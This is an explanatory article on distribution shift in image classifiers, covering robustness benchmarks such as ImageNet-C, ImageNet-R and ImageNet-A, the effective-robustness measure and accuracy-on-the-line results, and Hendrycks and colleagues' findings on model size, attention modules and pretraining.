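# Model size, self-attention and pretraining as ways to make models robust to distribution shift

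## What is distribution shift, and which changes to a model are said to help?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Most models lose accuracy when it occurs. Four changes to a model are often said to help: making it larger, building it with self-attention, pretraining it on a larger and more varied dataset, and starting its training from pretrained weights instead of random ones.

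*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) gives a clean example of distribution shift. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, to sort Google StreetView photographs of shopfronts into 20 types of business. The 200,000 training images came from the United States, Canada and Mexico, and were all taken in 2019 with a new camera system. The network got 27.2% wrong on further images from the same countries, year and camera, but 56.7% wrong on French shopfronts from the same year and camera. The types of business were the same, so the most likely reason the error doubled is that French buildings and shop designs look different. Other shifts can be nearly harmless. Using an older camera, or photographs from 2017 or 2018, raised the error by less than two percentage points.

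Training examples are sampled from the training distribution, which consists of all possible inputs with their correct labels and how often each pair occurs. Test examples are sampled from the test distribution, which is defined in the same way. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different distribution. The ID/OOD gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, in percentage points. The shopfront network has an ID accuracy of 72.8% and an OOD accuracy of 43.3% on examples from France, so its gap is 29.5 points.

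Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the same idea in terms of expected error. If a model $f$ has error $R_P(f)$ under the training distribution $P$, its error under a new distribution $Q$ is

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f),$$

where $\Delta$ is the price of the change. Classical learning theory bounds how far error on a finite sample can stray from $R_P$. It puts no bound on $\Delta$, and without further assumptions nothing could. Suppose some kind of input never occurs under $P$ but does occur under $Q$. Two worlds that label those inputs in opposite ways would produce identical training data, and no learner could be right in both. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore needs a particular shift attached to it.

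### Kinds of shift

Distribution shifts are commonly classified by which probabilities change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for a given input does not. In label shift, the labels change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses these three categories. Most image benchmarks test covariate shift (a cartoon penguin is still a penguin), so that category is too broad to be much use here, and sorting shifts by what changes in the picture works better. The usual starting point is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories, whose 50,000 validation images serve as the in-distribution (ID) test.

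The simplest distribution shift is image corruption. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, made by applying 15 algorithms to the ImageNet validation images. The algorithms add noise, blur, weather or digital artefacts, each at five severities. Many imitate problems that real cameras have, such as noise in low light or frost on the lens. Experimenters can increase the severity without changing anything else in the picture, which is rarely possible with collected photographs. The paper discourages training on the corruptions, because the corrupted test images would then no longer be a shift from the training data.

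Images can also shift in style. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to select only photographs, and ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues built, collects what those instructions excluded, such as paintings, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates the shift with a king penguin next to a cartoon penguin and a cheeseburger next to a toy one. For ImageNet-Sketch, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" each class name and kept black-and-white results. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so good results on both are not fully independent evidence of robustness.

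Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any distribution shift when they built ImageNet-V2, a new test set for ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they repeated the original collection process, using the same photo-sharing site, upload period and instructions to the crowd workers. Any remaining difference in accuracy between the old and new test sets has three possible sources. Years of reuse may have tuned models to the old images. The new sample may be harder by chance, though with 10,000 images chance accounts for about one point either way. Or the two procedures may differ systematically in some way nobody intended, which is the only one of the three sources that is distribution shift.

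ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and deleted every one that their two ResNet-50 classifiers got right, or for which either classifier gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained. A second automatic step, meant to keep the mistakes varied, cut these to 1,452, and people picked 80. The paper estimates that humans still get about 90% of the finished set right. ResNet-50 is a poor baseline on this set because it fails by construction, so another model can beat it partly by making different mistakes.

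| Benchmark | What differs from ImageNet | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts added by algorithm | 50,000, each in 75 versions | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, toys and other renditions in place of photographs | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, same collection process | 10,000 | 1,000 |
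| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified | 7,500 | 200 |

If a set covers only 200 classes, ID accuracy has to be measured on the same 200 for a fair comparison. All five sets date from 2019 or 2020 and are still in use. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) evaluates on all five, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) evaluates on three.

Some shifts change viewpoint or occlusion but keep the images photographic. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet, for which crowd workers photographed objects with controlled backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet. DeepFashion Remixed, another dataset from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, has its own training set of 48,000 clothing photographs, all with the same settings for size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom.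 Each of its eight test sets changes one of those settings.

The French shopfronts are an example of shifts in place and time. *WILDS* (2020) collects more examples from practical work: animals photographed by camera traps (iWildCam), tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from different years (FMoW). In the version that *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024) uses, a model trains on images from 243 camera traps and is tested on images from 48 new ones, or trains on slides from three hospitals and is tested on slides from another. *WILDS* also covers subpopulation shift, where the test data come from one group represented in the training data, perhaps a small one on which the model does badly.

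A broken spurious correlation is harder to see in the pictures. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in the new data. Sea turtles mostly appear in photographs of the sea and tortoises in photographs of land, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a classifier can score well by recognising water. Zhao reduces the case to two features. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A core feature determines it everywhere, while a spurious feature agrees with it only with probability $p_e$, which depends on the environment $e$. If $p_e$ is 0.95 in training and 0.10 in use, a model that relies only on the spurious feature falls from 95% accuracy to 10%, though the true rule has not changed. If every training environment has the same $p_e$, the training data can't be used to tell which feature is unstable. This kind of shift also overlaps with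 the others. ImageNet-A's filter removes many pictures that a model could classify from the background, and ObjectNet controls backgrounds directly.

### Natural shift and deliberate attack

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. By that definition, ImageNet-C is synthetic and the other test sets here are natural.

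An adversarial attack is a different problem. An attacker takes an input and searches for a small distortion that makes one particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the two goals side by side. Corruption robustness is average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions that ignore which model they will meet,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\Pr\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right],$$

while adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst distortion $\delta$ within a small budget $b$,

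$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \Pr\left(f(x+\delta) = y\right).$$

The evidence about the four changes concerns shifts without an attacker. The word "adversarial" in the title *Natural Adversarial Examples* refers to how the images in ImageNet-A were selected, since nobody altered the images themselves.

### The four changes

Size usually means the number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Designers increase it by adding layers or making them wider. ResNet-50 has about 25.5 million parameters, and the 152-layer ResNet-152 has about 60 million. The two share a design, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of size. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues examine the hypotheses that larger models, self-attention, data augmentation (training on artificially altered copies of images) and pretraining improve robustness.

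Self-attention concerns how information moves through the network. A convolutional network (CNN), such as ResNet, slides small filters across the image. Each filter covers a small neighbourhood, so evidence from opposite corners comes together only after many layers. A self-attention layer updates each part of the input with a weighted sum over all the parts, using weights it computes from the input. A transformer is a network built around such layers. Language models apply them to pieces of text, and a vision transformer (ViT) applies them to patches of an image. There is a plausible reason to expect a benefit. Wang and colleagues suspect that AlexNet, an early CNN, took a stethoscope for a hook because of its curve, and a layer that relates distant parts directly might make better use of the whole shape. (Their own remedy was a training penalty on local cues, without self-attention.)

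*The Many Faces of Robustness* uses "self-attention" in a different sense, for two modules added to a CNN, Squeeze-and-Excitation (SE) and CBAM. SE rescales whole feature channels, each of which records one learned pattern across the image, and CBAM also applies a mask over locations. Neither module updates every location using every other location, the way a transformer layer does. "Channel attention" is a better name, and evidence about these modules is weak evidence about transformers.

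Pretraining is training on a large general dataset before training on the task of interest. Fine-tuning is the further training on the task's own data. Some pretrained models can be used without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot use. For example, CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the written names of the classes. The hypothesis about data is that pretraining on more images, and on more varied ones, makes models more robust. ImageNet-21K holds about 14 million labelled images, ten times as many as the ordinary ImageNet training set, and Facebook researchers pretrained on roughly a billion Instagram pictures with hashtags as labels. Instagram is also more varied, since it contains the drawings and toys that ImageNet's rules excluded. ImageNet-R consists of such images, so it may hardly be a shift for a model that learned from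 Instagram. This is called test-set overlap, which means that the pretraining data contain examples of the same kind as a supposedly OOD test set.

Pretrained initialisation means starting task training from weights that pretraining has already shaped, rather than from random weights. Most models that start this way have also been trained on extra data, but this is not necessary. Ponnock pretrained a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, by hiding parts of each picture and having the network fill them in, then fine-tuned it on the same dataset. This gave the model a different starting point from one trained from scratch, without using a larger dataset.

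### Why the four are hard to separate

Suppose a ResNet-50 is trained from random weights on ImageNet, while a large vision transformer is pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's internal set of 300 million images, and then fine-tuned. The transformer has more parameters, uses self-attention instead of convolution, is trained on about 200 times as much data and starts fine-tuning from pretrained weights. If it loses less accuracy on sketches, any of these four differences could explain the result, as could differences in training time or data augmentation. The four also tend to occur together in practice, because few laboratories would train a small model on 300 million images.

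The solution is to change one thing at a time. *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, which studies how to predict a classifier's mistakes, compares its main vision transformer with one that differs only in fine-tuning, and with a smaller and a larger version. Ponnock keeps architecture and size fixed and trains three kinds of model. The first starts from random weights and the second from pretrained weights. The third starts from random weights, like the first, but is trained to reproduce the pretrained model's attention maps, which show which image patches draw information from which others. It therefore copies how the pretrained model routes information but has to learn its own features.

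Even when two models differ in only one respect, the changed model may score better on sketches just because it is more accurate on all images, including familiar photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy would predict.

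## How can a robustness gain be told from a gain in ordinary accuracy?

To calculate effective robustness, researchers take a collection of ordinary models, measure the ID and OOD accuracy of each, and fit a trend $b$ through the results. From the OOD accuracy of a model $f$ they then subtract the value that the trend gives for its ID accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - b\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big).$$

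A model exactly on the trend scores zero. The two simpler measures, OOD accuracy and the ID/OOD gap, can be calculated without a trend or other models.

The trend is usually a straight line, but only after each accuracy $x$ is converted to its logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The logit stretches both ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% is a larger step than going from 50% to 55%. Accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages could only hold over part of the range.

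### A worked example

Suppose the fitted line is logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 1. Model A has an ID accuracy of 80%, or a logit of 1.386. Subtracting 1 and converting back gives an expected OOD accuracy of 59.5%. Its actual OOD accuracy is 65%, so its effective robustness is +5.5 points. Model B has an ID accuracy of 90%. Its expected OOD accuracy is 76.8% and its actual OOD accuracy is 76%, so its effective robustness is −0.8 points.

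| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| OOD accuracy | 65% | 76% |
| ID/OOD gap | 15 points | 14 points |
| OOD accuracy the line predicts | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| Effective robustness | +5.5 points | −0.8 points |

B wins on OOD accuracy and on the gap, and A wins on effective robustness.

The gap mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. An ordinary model on this line loses 23 points at 50% ID accuracy, 13 points at 90% and less than 2 at 99%, so anything that makes the model better on familiar data will also narrow the gap. A model that guesses at random on both tests has no gap. The gap is still the right number for someone who wants to know how far to discount a laboratory test score.

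OOD accuracy is the right measure for choosing between finished models, as long as the OOD test resembles the conditions of use. A hospital choosing between A and B should pick B, even if B's higher OOD accuracy comes from being a better classifier in general, because patients benefit from correct answers either way. This is a fair objection to treating effective robustness as the goal.

Researchers use effective robustness to find out what a technique did. If a technique moves a model along the line but never above it, another route to the same ID accuracy would probably have brought the same OOD gain, perhaps more easily. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, still uses this idea. It removes the effect of ID performance before correlating scores on pairs of OOD tests, because otherwise the correlations would mostly reflect the tendency of better models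 to score higher on every test.

### Most robustness techniques stay on the line

In 2020, Taori and colleagues measured 204 ImageNet models in 213 evaluation settings. The models included 78 standard ones, trained on the usual ImageNet training set with no robustness technique. The researchers used only these to set the baseline. Another 86 used a robustness technique, such as special data augmentation or adversarial training (training on images that an attack has distorted). A further 30 were trained on much more data, in some cases the billion Instagram pictures.

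The line fitted to the standard models accounted for almost all of the variation in their OOD accuracy on ImageNet-V2 ($r^2 = 1.00$ after rounding) and 95% of it on ObjectNet ($r^2 = 0.95$). Most of the robustness techniques gave no consistent gain over these lines on natural shifts, even when they worked well on synthetic ones.

More training data was the main exception, though its effect was small and uneven. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes came out 2.1 points above the line, and several Instagram models 1.5 points. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a large network that used Google's JFT-300M, gained 1.1 points, which cut the loss on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. A ResNet-101 trained on the same images was 0.23 points *below* the line. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points, though test-set overlap may explain part of that. (Data augmentation also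 helped on ImageNet-R, which is part of a dispute between this group and Hendrycks's.)

Taori and colleagues also cut the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size, and separately cut the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125. These cuts changed the models' accuracy but not their effective robustness. Adding more images of the same kind seems to make a model more accurate without making it more robust, at least up to the size of ImageNet. The experiment doesn't show whether this holds for larger training sets, where the extra data usually also come from a different source.

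High effective robustness can also come with a worse model. One of the natural shifts uses video. The ID score is accuracy on a chosen frame, and the OOD score is accuracy on the worst of the nearly identical frames around it. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line on one such dataset, ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But adversarial training had also lowered their accuracy on the ordinary frames, and the ResNet-50s among them ended up 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same network without the treatment. Taori and colleagues therefore report a second figure, relative robustness, which is simply the change in OOD accuracy that a technique causes:

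$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f),$$

where $f'$ is the model with the technique and $f$ the same model without it. They count a technique as useful only if both figures are positive. This meets the hospital's objection about halfway, because a technique that costs OOD accuracy fails the test however far above the line it lands.

ImageNet-A needs separate treatment. It consists of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet goes with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. The baseline is therefore two line segments that meet at a sharp bend, and a large jump on ImageNet-A may come from a modest gain in ordinary accuracy.

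### How general is the line?

A baseline is only reliable if the fit behind it is good. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested the fit on more than 3,000 models and several kinds of shift. Many of the models were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image, to vision transformers. The fit used the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale.

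| Shift | $R^2$ of the linear fit |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a re-collected test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years (FMoW) | 0.984 |
| New camera traps (iWildCam), pretrained models | 0.881 |
| New camera traps (iWildCam), models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10.2, old and new methods fell on the same line, as did networks of different sizes, networks stopped early in training, and networks trained on as little as 1% of the training images. These choices only moved models along the line. Where the fit is this tight, a larger model's gain on shifted data is usually about what its ID accuracy predicts.

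The effect of pretraining was less consistent across datasets. Networks that started from ImageNet weights stayed on the common line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but followed a different line for the camera traps.

Classical theory gives no reason to expect such lines. It bounds how far apart ID and OOD accuracy can be, which leaves a wide band that models could fill in any pattern. Miller and colleagues therefore built a small mathematical example that does produce a line. There are two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with centre $y\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers according to the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so its accuracy is

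$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \|\theta\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply the centre by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and push the centre a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Putting the new values into the same formula and applying the probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, to both sides gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top \Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

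The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but when the dimension $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Real photographs do not follow spherical Gaussian distributions, so the example is more useful for showing how its result can fail. The second term stays small only if $\theta$ is unrelated to $\Delta$. If the pretraining data carry information about the direction of the shift, a model can land above the line. This is one possible reason pretraining helps on some shifts and not on others.

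The example also requires the cloud to keep its shape. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes that shape because it adds the same spread in every direction, while images vary far more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

For the tissue slides in Camelyon17, there was no usable line for predicting accuracy under shift from ID accuracy. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Effective robustness has little meaning there, because there is no reliable expected accuracy to compare a model against.

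### Models with different training data

Models trained on different data have different ID tests, but researchers comparing them often used ImageNet as the ID test for all of them. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of ID test can decide which models look more robust. It compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned pictures, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust over most of the range when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ID test was held-out YFCC pictures.

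A model tends to do worse on an ID test that matches another model's training data instead of its own. The line then predicts a low OOD accuracy for the model, and its actual OOD accuracy is higher.

Shi and colleagues propose using both ID tests at once. With accuracies $x$ and $y$ on the two tests, the baseline becomes a plane on the logit scale:

$$\operatorname{logit} b(x, y) = w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + c.$$

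Among models trained on ImageNet, on a 15-million-picture sample of the web collection LAION, or on mixtures of the two, ImageNet accuracy alone predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R with an $R^2$ of 0.216. Using accuracy on both ImageNet and LAION test sets raised this to 0.982. It also reduced the LAION models' average effective robustness over four shifted test sets from 6.0 points to zero. The paper concludes that image-and-caption models such as CLIP have no real advantage in effective robustness when used zero-shot. However, ready-made LAION models that were not used in the fit still had 7.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8.

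How much of the robustness gain this explains is debatable. The plane accounts for the LAION models' correct answers on ImageNet-R by their accuracy on LAION test pictures. If those pictures include drawings, that accuracy already partly measures the skill ImageNet-R is supposed to test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that test sets like ImageNet-R may be less OOD for models with large-scale pretraining. Their method also requires knowing what every model trained on, so it can't be used on models whose makers keep the data private.

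### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

The line can also slope downwards. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten DenseNet-121 convolutional networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, higher ID accuracy mostly went with lower accuracy on data from the new hospital.

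The range of ID accuracies was narrow, and the pattern was hard to see. The researchers therefore trained more last layers in groups of 24, penalizing any two in a group that relied on the same features. These layers covered a wider range of ID accuracies. Across them, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then clearly fell.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse pattern. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Comparing only finished models would produce roughly the same plot. They also found inverse patterns, to different extents, on four of five other datasets.

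Spurious correlations alone can make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. Teney and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that using one more spurious feature can lower the error on ID data and raise it on OOD data. They make no claim about how common such cases are, and admit that this is hard to estimate. But people usually choose the model with the best ID accuracy, and where this happens they discard the best OOD models before testing them on OOD data.

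### What a clean line leaves out

If spurious correlations can make the line slope downwards, a benchmark with a clean upward line may not test for them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument formally.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from medical images, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, so a model that looks for tubes scores well on the collection but misses untreated patients. A test will expose such a model only if it breaks the link between tube and disease. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* specifies that, outside the training distribution, the misleading correlation must reverse or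 become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. On a test like that, reliance on the tube raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, so the two can't have a strong positive correlation across models. When Salaudeen and colleagues checked widely used benchmarks, including datasets from *WILDS*, most still showed a strong positive correlation.

ImageNet-V2 and the satellite images are still useful tests, since new photographs and later years are real shifts that people care about. The problem for effective robustness is that it relies on a close linear fit between accuracy in and out of distribution, which is most likely on datasets that don't test for a harmful spurious correlation.

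Even when OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy over a whole test set, the trend may fail for some groups of images within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD sets for such groups. They found some, at times making up more than half of the set, where models with higher ID accuracy did *worse*. A search for such groups will probably find some, so the strength of the evidence depends on their size and on the finding that the images in them are semantically related. In the conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that pooling unlike examples *can* produce the upward trend. Even so, a user whose cases all resemble one of these groups could pick the wrong model by relying on overall OOD accuracy.

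## What did Hendrycks and colleagues find in image models?

In two papers, Hendrycks and colleagues tested larger networks, attention modules and pretraining on more data. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019; CVPR 2021) used ImageNet-A, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020; ICCV 2021) used ImageNet-C and four new test sets. Each change helped on some distribution shifts but not all.

Neither paper isolates the effect of pretrained initialisation, because every pretrained network had also seen more images than the baseline. The group's text experiments are in a separate 2020 paper.

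### The test sets

Earlier natural test sets often changed the time, the camera and the place together, so nobody could tell which had caused a loss of accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to isolate the cause. Their shopfront and clothing photographs come with records of how each was taken, so they could change one property at a time.

Most of ImageNet-R came from Flickr, through searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers picked out the pictures that showed a lighthouse, and graduate students then removed wrong labels and pictures that fitted more than one class. The researchers kept only 200 classes, partly because some objects are rarely drawn (strawberries were easier to find than radiators). They also wanted mistakes to be serious, unlike confusing drawings of a Norwich terrier and a Norfolk terrier, which few people could tell apart.

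Real Blurry Images is a set of 1,000 Flickr photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers found them by searching for each class name plus "blurry". The blur in these photographs is natural, unlike the artificial blurs in ImageNet-C.

In DeepFashion Remixed, every training photograph shows clothes at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back and without zoom. One photograph can contain several garments, so models are scored by mean average precision (mAP) instead of plain accuracy. mAP measures how well a model ranks photographs that contain a given type of garment above those that don't, averaged over all types.

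ImageNet-A contains only photographs that both of the ResNet-50s used for filtering misclassified on all ten crops. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues report that the networks associate nails with wood, shovels with snow and hummingbirds with feeders. The networks also classified the same swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames.

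### The models and the results

The baseline is a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set. To test pretraining, the researchers used a version first trained on ImageNet-21K. To test size, they used ResNet-152 and some larger networks of related designs.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested "self-attention" by adding CBAM or SE modules to a CNN. Neither module is the kind of self-attention that transformers use, so we can learn little about transformers from these results. The only transformers in either paper are three sizes of DeiT, which the researchers tested on ImageNet-A.

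Results on ImageNet-C use a relative measure from Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 paper. For a corruption $c$ at severities $s = 1, \dots, 5$, they divide the model's total error by that of AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s} E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. A score of 100 means the model is about as bad as AlexNet.

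| Test | ResNet-50 | With ImageNet-21K pretraining | With CBAM | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, error % (ID) | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet-C, mCE | 76.7 | 65.8 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| Real Blurry Images, error % | 58.7 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 54.3 |
| ImageNet, the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, error % (ID) | 7.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| ImageNet-R, error % | 63.9 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 58.7 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy % | 2.2 | 11.4 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
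| DeepFashion Remixed, mAP (ID) | 77.6 | 80.8 | 77.4 (SE) | 80.0 |
| DeepFashion Remixed, mAP (OOD) | 55.1 | 58.3 | 55.3 (SE) | 57.1 |

### Corruptions and blur

All three changes improved performance on ImageNet-C, and accuracy on clean photographs can't fully explain the gains. Pretraining and CBAM each brought ResNet-50 to 22.4% error on clean photographs, but the pretrained network was 4.2 points better on corrupted ones. ResNet-152 had the lowest error on clean photographs but did worse than the pretrained ResNet-50 on corrupted ones.

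The effects varied widely by corruption, so the average error depends a good deal on which corruptions are in the set. In the full results from Hendrycks and colleagues, pretraining lowered the corruption error from 77 to 54 for pixelation and from 71 to 53 for altered contrast, but only from 89 to 84 for glass blur. SE made no difference on contrast. On elastic distortion, it lowered the error from 85 to 73, while pretraining lowered it only to 81.

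The gain from size continued in bigger networks. In a separate set of training runs with different code, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and ResNet-500 scored 80.6, 74.0 and 68.5.

The gains on real blur were smaller, at 4.4 points for ResNet-152, 3.9 for pretraining and 2.2 for CBAM. With only 1,000 photographs, a difference of two points between two networks could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence for CBAM.

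### Artwork and toys

Only increasing model size clearly helped on ImageNet-R, and it did so in three families of CNN. In the ResNeXt family, for example, error fell from 62.3% with 25 million parameters to 57.5% with 88 million.

A fairer test of the other two changes compares networks with nearly the same ID error. ResNet-101, which is between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 in size, got 7.1% wrong on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes, while the pretrained and CBAM versions of ResNet-50 got 7.0% wrong. On ImageNet-R, ResNet-101 improved on the baseline by 3.2 points, pretraining by 1.1 and CBAM by 0.7. Pretraining and CBAM therefore made the network about as accurate on photographs as doubling its depth did, but improved its accuracy on ImageNet-R much less.

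This also fits the results of Taori and colleagues, who disagree with Hendrycks's group on other points. They found that several ResNets trained on the full ImageNet collection, or on 100 million pictures from the YFCC dataset, had effective robustness near or below zero on ImageNet-R. They fit their trend line partly to plain ResNets of different sizes. Size does help, but by that measure much of the gain is what we would expect from a more accurate network.

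Adding SE to larger networks made them slightly worse on ImageNet-R, although it made all of them better on photographs:

| Network | ID error without SE, with SE | ImageNet-R error without SE, with SE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 7.1%, 6.7% | 60.7%, 61.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8%, 6.6% | 58.7%, 60.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 6.8%, 5.9% | 58.0%, 59.6% |

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that self-attention hurts robustness here. The 0.3-point rise for ResNet-101 is small enough to be chance. With 30,000 test pictures, the other two rises are too large to be explained by which pictures were chosen, but they could still come from differences between training runs. The tables give one figure per network and no spread over repeated runs.

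### The Instagram model

Pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures produced by far the largest gain on ImageNet-R. A ResNeXt-101's error fell from 57.5% to 24.2%, a drop of 33.3 points. (The paper's text gives 37.5%, apparently a slip.) The gap between ID and OOD error fell from 51.3 points to 20.1.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless marked pretraining as unhelpful on ImageNet-R. They suspected that the Instagram training data overlapped with the test set, since they had no reason to think it excluded artwork, but they could not check without seeing the training images. They gave more weight to the results from pretraining on ImageNet-21K, where the extra data hardly helped.

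I think they are right to discount the result as evidence that pretraining prepares a model for shifts nobody anticipated, but it is still useful to someone who needs a model to recognise drawings.

Taori and colleagues raised the same problem and asked the makers of the Instagram dataset how many renditions it contained. Until they had an answer, they treated the score as a measure of how much a large, uncurated collection of social-media pictures helps, whether or not it includes drawings.

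The Instagram model also improved on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, where drawings can't explain the gains. Its mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 66.7 to 51.7, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 10.2% to 45.4%. The photographs in these test sets may still resemble Instagram pictures more than they resemble ImageNet's, so some overlap with the pretraining data is possible here too.

### Clothing photographs

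On DeepFashion Remixed, when the OOD score improved, the ID score improved about as much. Pretraining raised the OOD score from 55.1 to 58.3 and the ID score from 77.6 to 80.8, so the gap stayed at 22.5 points. ResNet-152 improved the ID score slightly more than the OOD score, and SE changed neither by more than 0.2 points.

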